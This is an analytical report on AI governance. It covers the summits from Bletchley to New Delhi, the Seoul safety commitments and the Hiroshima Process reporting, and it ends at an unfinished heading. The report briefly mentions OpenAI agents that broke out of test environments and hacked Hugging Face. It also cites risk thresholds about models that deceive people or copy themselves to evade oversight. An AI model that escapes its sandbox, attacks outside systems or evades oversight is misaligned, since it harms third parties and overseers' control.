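# Can the United Kingdom and Japan lead international AI governance?

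## What leading on AI governance means

AI governance is the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its most contested part concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, known as frontier developers, build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They depend on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Some lawmakers now use compute to decide which models count as frontier. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank with support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

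Since 2023, the United Kingdom and Japan have tried to shape the rules for AI, a technology dominated by the US and China. Both are middle powers, a term that Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, applies in AI to countries that cannot compete with those two but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, suggests "the G20 without the US and China" as shorthand and adds that a middle power needs some way to gain a niche or leverage of its own.

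Such a state has little power over foreign companies. CERRE points out that regulating its own smaller firms instead may only push them further behind. Middle powers therefore rely on soft law, meaning principles, codes and declarations that states or companies follow without a legal duty. CERRE adds that middle powers have typically passed no AI-specific legislation, which is slightly too sweeping because Japan passed a light AI law in 2025.

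### What the large powers bring

The United States has the major AI companies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race that America must win, and one of its three aims is to spread American chips, models and standards worldwide. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the US rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

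This is the federal executive's position, and other Americans disagree with it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI went to the UN that week to ask for oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). California and New York have their own frontier AI laws, which the administration opposes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

China has the main rival models, many of them free to download, and prefers the UN as the place to discuss rules. Its 2017 development plan aimed at world leadership in AI by 2030. It then regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The "AI+" Initiative of August 2025 shifted the emphasis to spreading AI through the economy, and it also presents AI as an international public good that countries should share under UN auspices. CERRE notes that Beijing wants a global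 governance system but does not expressly call for the same policies everywhere. China can also bring rivals together and set the agenda. It chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in 2026, and in November its senior official, Chen Xu, announced that the members, who include the US and Japan, had reached consensus on safe AI use (Stan, 2026). This is the host's own account, and hosts tend to describe their meetings as successful.

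The European Union can influence AI governance through its market and its AI Act, which covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. The EU hopes for wider influence through the Brussels effect, a term that the legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised for the spread of EU rules abroad. Companies that want European customers must follow EU rules, and they apply those rules everywhere if making separate versions of a product costs more than making one. Their home governments then face less resistance when they copy the rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), judges that this effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Europe has few frontier developers, and many states that might have copied its law have turned to softer rules or to bilateral deals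 with the United States or China.

The Act applies in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the duties on providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety law. New bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material started on 2 December 2026.

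The part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI has taken effect, while much of the rest has been delayed. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU therefore has direct power over foreign companies, whether or not other governments copy the Act. There is less evidence that they are copying it. CERRE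 observes that California's definitions of advanced models parallel the European ones. California may have borrowed them, or the two legislatures may only have faced the same drafting problem.

### Routes and forums open to a middle power

A state with no frontier developers of its own and a smaller market has to lead by other means. It can host summits, as Britain did at Bletchley Park in 2023, though participants may sign a declaration and then ignore it. It can train its own staff to test frontier models, which is useful to both developers and other governments as long as developers give it access. More slowly, it can help shape the technical standards that engineers write on international committees and that buyers and regulators later rely on. It can also pass a domestic law that other countries copy, or work through alliances, trading something a stronger partner needs for access or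 a say in decisions.

Several overlapping forums work on AI governance. The G7, which includes Britain and Japan but not China, began the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI under Japan's 2023 presidency. The G20 includes China, and Britain wants it to adopt an AI safety agreement, the Manchester Compact, in 2027. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has absorbed the Global Partnership on AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026). Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization draft technical standards, and a series of AI summits has run since Bletchley, with the next in Geneva in 2027. CERRE distinguishes the UN, where states talk to states and the companies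 that build AI are not necessarily present, from the G7, OECD and summits, which include companies but usually fewer governments, mostly from the Global North.

### Four tests of leadership

Hosting a meeting is easy to mistake for leading. Four tests help to separate the two:

1. Agenda: did the state put the subject, or its own framing of it, on the table?
2. Adoption: did others take up its text or its method?
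3. Behaviour: did frontier developers or major powers change what they do?
4. Durability: did the result outlast its sponsor, whether a minister, a government or a one-year presidency?

A summit can quickly pass the first two tests. Behaviour is the hardest to establish, because a company that signs a code might have done the same things without it. The best evidence is a costly practice that the company began after the agreement and attributes to it. Durability often depends on legal form. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI coincided with close coordination between the US and the EU, and both ended when Trump took office.

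### Deadlock or brokerage

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the political economy of AI makes global coordination nearly impossible, and that better summits or clearer principles will not fix this. They give several reasons. The US has no incentive to accept outside limits on an industry it can regulate at home when it chooses. China cannot accept checks that would reveal its training processes or its models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to third parties. International bodies cannot enforce anything against either country, and the UN's search for consensus tends to weaken its texts. Companies hold the information, money and staff that a regulator would need. Governments no longer trust the same evidence, so they cannot agree on what the risks are.

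They think a crisis, such as a financial failure or the loss of control over an AI system, might break the deadlock. Chernobyl led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board. They do not expect a crisis to yield good rules by itself, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. The states that gain will be those that already have draft treaties, technical institutes and back-channels. On this view, Britain and Japan cannot obtain binding global rules now, but they can do the preparatory work.

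A binding, verifiable agreement that Washington and Beijing accepted outside a crisis would count against the deadlock thesis. So would a frontier developer's acceptance of burdensome limits from a state that could not compel it. But the thesis needs a clear definition of "crisis", because without one it could be made to fit any outcome. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which cites a brief by the UN's scientific panel. In September the US and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). A supporter of the thesis can call this a small crisis followed by a small agreement, while a critic can call it cooperation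 without catastrophe. The deal puts no announced limit on what either country may build, so the claim about binding rules still stands.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) starts from a different obstacle, the opacity of AI. Nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a given output, even with access to its weights, and both competition and security policy push developers to disclose less. Trust therefore has to come from procedures such as certificates, audits and disclosure duties, much as regulators approve medicines on the strength of trials without fully understanding how they work. If the US and China cannot verify each other's capabilities or promises, a third state with credible institutions may be able to certify, translate and mediate. Tran calls such countries technological swing states. They have technical capacity and room to manoeuvre between the rivals, but they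 cannot impose rules on everyone.

Tran's three cases give the idea some support. South Korea hedged. After the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Seoul secured waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants with American equipment. Singapore works with rival powers on separate tasks, and industry groups have adopted its 2019 governance framework as a template. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to turn discussion towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds that language in later negotiations. This is a modest record by the four tests. India did well on agenda and Singapore on adoption. Only South Korea clearly changed a major power's behaviour, and it won an exemption for its own companies, which Washington was hinting by mid-2025 that it might withdraw. Tran does not claim that a central position leads directly to leverage.

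Neither Britain nor Japan is among these cases. Their alliances with the US do not rule them out, since South Korea is also a US ally, but South Korea's bargaining power came from chips that both the US and China need. Leicht's reason for doubt is that no middle power controls the compute, model weights or advanced systems its plans depend on. If the US and China restrict access to their best models for security reasons, Leicht expects middle powers to have to pick one of them as a patron, and a state in that position would make a poor broker.

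If the United States and China are unwilling to accept limits on AI, a trustworthy auditor is of little use to them, and Trump's UN speech supports this reading. If they would accept limits but cannot check each other, the auditor matters much more, although China's objection to outside access would confine the audit to procedures. The brokerage thesis would weaken if the two countries kept settling AI questions directly, or if neither would accept a third country's tests as evidence. They have already settled one question directly, in the September agreement their leaders reached at their own summit in Washington. That agreement is unfinished, and public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

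Some governments would rather begin without the United States or China. CERRE recommends that the EU build a countermodel with the middle powers. 정 reported that Emmanuel Macron proposed at the UN in September that countries pool money and compute to develop an advanced open-source model. Uuk notes that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI and that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the American midterms. A coalition of this kind could set an agenda and adopt common texts without American consent. It would be harder for it to change what American developers do. Its strongest asset there would be the European market, where those companies already have to answer the Commission's questions.

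## The AI summits from Bletchley Park onward

Britain started the main series of international AI summits. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India have since held summits, and each host has chosen its own theme.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British organisers wanted a small meeting on a narrow subject. According to the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), they limited it to two kinds of risk from frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. These were misuse, such as planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system no longer follows human values and intentions. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council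 of Europe.

Some critics thought this focus suited the companies. Four developers had promoted the term "frontier AI" in July 2023 when they launched an industry body, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* describes the suspicion that they hoped to delay regulation and keep their existing products out of it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term". The British definition did shift over time, because it covered models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so a model could fall outside it once more advanced ones appeared.

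The case for Bletchley's narrow subject is that nobody else was covering it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that Bletchley was unique in taking seriously the companies' stated aim of building artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Other forums already dealt with the wider social issues. Britain had found a gap, and a middle power has a better chance of leading on a neglected subject than on one that larger governments already control.

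Sunak also decided to invite China. A week before the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that any serious strategy had to involve "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. In a letter quoted in City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she wrote that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and would not keep to anything it agreed. China attended and signed the summit declaration. In his closing remarks, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said this proved the doubters wrong. It answered those who thought China would never sign, but Truss had doubted that China would comply, and the declaration required very little of its signatories.

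The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Japan, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in their own countries, while accepting that approaches would differ with national circumstances and laws. The declaration set no limits on AI development, and the only date it gave was 2024, when the participants hoped to meet again.

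On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. It included ten countries, the EU and leading companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Japan as a participant but not China. The governments planned to build public-sector expertise in evaluating models before and after release, work towards shared methods, and share results where they safely could. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute.

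Sunak called this a "landmark agreement", but its terms were loose. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models. They did not agree on how much access testers would get, how long before release they would get it or what would happen if a model did badly in a test. The governments also took responsibility mainly for models developed in their own countries, which in practice left most of the work to the US government. Six months later, three of the four large developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to give the British institute pre-release access to their models, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

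Participants at Bletchley discussed much stronger measures. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others proposed that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or should test models early in training. The UK government listed these as ideas for future sessions. Britain had the convening power to put such ideas before both the US and China, but it could not oblige the next hosts to take them up. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged the event a success for Sunak, but said that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership.

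### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain ran the next summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024 and widened the theme from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration with an annex on cooperation in safety science, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Britain and Japan signed all of the summit's texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The leaders also promised to support the practical use of the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which was a gain for Japan in particular.

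The ministers went further than the Bletchley summit had. They agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and they gave examples. A model might help a non-state group make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China attended, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory. China may have objected to the thresholds or to another part of the text. Britain could not get China to sign this more specific statement, six months after persuading it to sign a general one about AI's dangers at Bletchley.

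The most important product of Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, shows what they undertook to do:

- assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release
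- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them
- describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if they could not do so
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the summit in France.

A promise not to build a model is strong on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them. It may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. The text encourages companies to share this information with "trusted actors", especially the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. Britain helped to obtain these promises, but the text gives it no particular right to check on the American companies that made most of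 them.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

By about March 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had issued a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six, including Zhipu AI and France's Mistral AI, had published none. Among the original sixteen signatories, ten had a framework and four had published nothing.

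The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the companies more harshly because it checked what each document said as well as whether it existed. In February 2025 it found that ten of the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. It gave no company more than a B-minus and failed six, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

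It is harder to tell how much of this the Seoul summit caused. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such policies to September 2023, before Bletchley, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had one before Seoul, so the summit can hardly have prompted theirs. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are better evidence of its influence, since all four published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. The deadline very probably made them write down a policy, but a published framework cannot show whether it changed how they handled any model.

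The frameworks have also proved easy to loosen. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it explains why in public, and some companies have since made their commitments vaguer or weaker. Many thresholds still depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, although the signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether they had crossed one. The practice of publishing frameworks has lasted better than their wording. Seoul may have helped to make it seem normal, but California's legislature made it compulsory for the largest frontier developers with a 2025 law.

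### Paris, February 2025

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and shifted the emphasis to investment and economic opportunity. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, reports in his RUSI commentary that companies and researchers had to present their work on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. The final statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

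About 60 countries, including China, India and Japan, signed that statement, pledging to make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", BBC News' *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported.

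The British government said it agreed with much of the text but objected that the statement gave too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a Downing Street spokesman denies that Britain was following Washington, insisting that "this isn't about the US" and describing the decision as one of national interest. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated both objections in almost the same words and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

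Few outside government found this convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. An expert comment in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* attributed the decision to strategic alignment with the US and an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners, which fits the critics' explanation better than Downing Street's.

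Still, the official explanation has some merit. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted far more on frontier risks in the text, also dismissed the leaked draft as vague and without firm commitments. He cites a report in The Times that American officials had told the organisers to leave out existential risk, the environment and the UN. A British government that cared about the aims of Bletchley had good reason to be disappointed by what remained. But the declaration that Britain itself wrote and signed in 2023 was also short on practical detail.

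### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused it on development. The declaration opens with a Sanskrit principle that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Its seven pillars, or chakras, include skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. Safety remains as part of a pillar on secure and trusted AI. Companies also announced some new voluntary commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

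The declaration attracted the widest support of the series. ThePrint (2026) reported endorsements from 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, China, Britain and Japan. Three more countries had joined by 24 February, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India won this support for a non-binding text. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found plenty of investment but few firm commitments, and reported mixed feelings among those who had hoped the summit would give middle powers more of a say.

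Britain sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to the 2026 summit. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), published as the summit began, emphasises growth, jobs and public services, a change from Britain's message at Bletchley. France and India had changed the agenda that Britain set there, and by 2026 Britain had gone along with the change, at least at the summits.

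The signatures also bear on the argument about Paris:

| Summit and main text | US | China | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

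Britain has signed every summit statement that the United States signed and refused the only one the US refused. This could be coincidence, since there has been only one refusal, and the Indian text may have satisfied British officials on security where the French one had not. But Japan, which relies on the US for its defence, signed in Paris when the US did not, so an American ally evidently had a choice. Japan has been the steadier participant, although it also had less to lose because the summits were not seen as Japanese.

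### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most durable product is a scientific report. In his speech before Bletchley, Sunak proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The countries at the summit agreed, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the expert panel. Bengio leads a group of academics who write the report, and an advisory panel with representatives of the participating countries comments on it.

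This arrangement is looser than the IPCC's, in which governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's writers have the final say over their report. They look for findings that the evidence supports and experts broadly accept, and they describe disagreements among experts instead of negotiating a common position. This method is quicker, which matters because a two-year-old assessment of AI is nearly useless, and it prevents any single government from striking out a sentence it dislikes. The drawback is that governments never have to accept the conclusions, so a minister who has only sent an adviser can dismiss the report more easily than a climate summary that he or she has approved.

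An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out before the Seoul summit, where the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they meant to use such assessments to guide their policies. The first full edition followed in January 2025. At the Paris summit a few days later, the organisers put the discussion of it in a back room, according to RUSI. The second full edition, by more than 100 experts and again led by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

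The report has therefore outlasted Sunak, who lost office in July 2024, and a French host with little interest in its subject. It is Britain's most durable result from the series, and it has been widely adopted, with dozens of governments supplying advisers. There is much less evidence that it has influenced behaviour. The ministers in Seoul had a shared account of the risks when they promised thresholds, but the promise still lapsed. The report may also face competition from the UN's scientific panel, which has a wider membership.

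### Geneva in 2027, and Japan's bid

Switzerland will host the next summit. After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to return the series to its original subject. He thought a single meeting on acceleration, extreme risks, inclusion and present harms would produce diluted texts. He preferred separate talks on the security of the most advanced models, which Washington might find less threatening because they would not require broad regulation. Britain appears to have reached a similar view, since it is now pursuing the Manchester Compact through the G20.

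On 10 July 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the minister responsible for AI, Kimi Onoda, to work quickly with the countries concerned so that Japan could host an AI summit soon. She was speaking at a meeting of the government's AI strategy headquarters and did not give a year or theme for the summit (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026).

Most of her speech was about using "trustworthy AI" throughout the economy, with public and private investment in robotics and in AI for particular industries. She presented the summit as a way to pursue that transformation with other countries, which would suit a meeting in the style of Paris or New Delhi. But she also spoke of cyberattacks, and promised to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute and make sure the government can evaluate highly capable models. Britain brought these concerns to Bletchley and France later sidelined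 them, but Japan could make them central again as host.

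## The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's main contribution to international AI rules is the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders launched in Hiroshima in May 2023, during Japan's presidency of the group. On 30 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have had a standard way to report publicly on how they follow the code.

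### A code between American and European preferences

In 2023 the G7 governments wanted some common rules for generative AI but disagreed about legislation. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, while Japan and the United States took a more hands-off approach, as Reuters reported just before the G7 adopted its code of conduct. A treaty would have had little chance in Washington, and the Europeans were unlikely to give up their law for a looser text.

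The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers developers "voluntary guidance" and leaves each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way, so the EU could continue legislating without the US having to do the same. The voluntary format also suited Japan, which had little power over foreign developers and later took a similarly light approach at home in its AI Promotion Act of 2025.

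The negotiators worked quickly. G7 ministers announced on 7 September 2023 that they would write principles and a code, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and the leaders had both texts less than eight weeks later. It helped that the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* builds on principles the OECD had adopted in 2019. In December the G7 added principles for everyone involved with AI, including those who only use it.

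### The eleven actions

Three of the code's eleven actions concern a developer's control over its own systems. A developer should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, starting before release (action 1). After release, it should look for and address vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse (action 2). It should also invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders (action 6), because anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safety measures.

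Three more actions concern disclosure. A developer should publish what its systems can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate (action 3). It should share information about incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics (action 4). It should adopt and publish policies for governance and risk management, including privacy (action 5).

Two actions cover a model's training data and its output. Developers should control their training data and protect personal information and intellectual property (action 11). Where technically feasible, they should also use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content (action 7). The other three actions have wider aims: research on reducing AI's risks (action 8), systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education (action 9), and international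 technical standards (action 10).

Some of these actions are much easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a company has published a description of a model's limitations, but can hardly tell whether it has given enough priority to global health. None of the actions has a numerical threshold or a deadline. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stricter in this respect because they required companies to set their own thresholds.

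### How a company reports

At first, nobody could tell which companies were following the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7, then under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD in March 2024 to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025.

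Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI could file a report under the original rules, provided it was based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or another country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups. The questionnaire, published as the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections:

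1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and keeping information secure
3. transparency about AI systems
4. company governance and the handling of incidents
5. marking AI-generated content
6. research and investment in safety
7. benefits to people and the world.

Most of the questions were open-ended, with no minimum or maximum answer length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the whole exercise takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can find the information. They can pass a blank copy around the company before they submit their answers online and tick a box to confirm their accuracy.

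The OECD then publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name. It does not review or verify them, and it warns readers that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. It invites organisations to update their reports every year, but cannot penalise those that do not.

On 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, the OECD launched a second version of the reporting form in Paris. The OECD (2026) says the new form is simpler for small companies, covers AI agents, and separates the questions for model developers from those for companies that build applications or use AI. The OECD still does not verify the answers.

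### OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the longer reports by a frontier developer, at 30 pages. Asked how often it reviews its security measures, OpenAI answered that it does so continuously and that an independent third party audits them at least once a year, including the way it handles vulnerabilities. This answer is specific enough that a customer or regulator could later hold the company to it. But OpenAI did not name the auditor or give any findings, so readers have to take its word that the audits happen and are thorough.

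OpenAI's answer about incidents is much vaguer. The OECD asked whether the company shares information about AI incidents with others "as appropriate" and whether it reports them publicly. OpenAI said it does so "when appropriate", through direct contact with customers and partners, legal disclosures where required, and public posts about incidents with a broader impact. It did not say what counts as an incident, how serious one has to be before it is reported, or how soon it would tell anyone. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could have worked out from this answer whom the company had meant to inform, or when.

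The OECD's wording is partly to blame, since it asked for information "as appropriate" and OpenAI could answer "when appropriate". The question about the sources of training data uses the same phrase, and OpenAI replied that it discloses those sources only "at a high level", to protect trade secrets.

### Who has filed

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in the first round and 35 in the second.

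| Country | First round, 2025 | Second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed reports in both rounds. Google filed in the first and appears to have filed again in the second. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers have never filed. No British organisation has filed either, although the British government has promised to help promote the process.

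More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to report under the new version, but fewer than half had done so six months later. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had not reported, and neither had Amazon, which had filed in 2025.

Most of the growth came from France, which went from no reports to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency. Its filers include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and several small software companies. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has filed twice. Reports like these may help customers and spread good habits, but they have little to do with the risks of the most capable models.

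### The quality of the reports

The fullest study so far is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They read 24 first-round reports, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They think the framework is valuable and could become more so, but found most of the answers general and hard to verify. Companies often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. The companies described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave figures showing how well it worked.

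The reports were also hard to compare, although the OECD had designed the framework partly for comparison. Thirteen organisations described their practices as a whole, ten also gave details of particular models, and one concentrated on a single model. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest and Anthropic's had 10, according to a table Bogen and colleagues published with the study.

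They suspected that developers under intense public scrutiny might give less detail than others and refer readers to their own documents. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) fits this description. Almost every answer directs the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. The website may well be more informative than a completed form, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so the OECD has no fixed record of most of what the company was telling the public in April 2025.

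Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer in the form itself and disclose whether anyone has independently audited their statements. They also suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when buying AI.

Ranking the reports would put more pressure on organisations that file weak ones, but participants dislike the idea. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed 11 of the first organisations to file and met objections when they proposed scoring the reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* records the same complaint, that a ranking could penalise honesty and deter participation. The objection is reasonable, because companies that expect a low score can stop filing.

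### Has the code changed what companies do?

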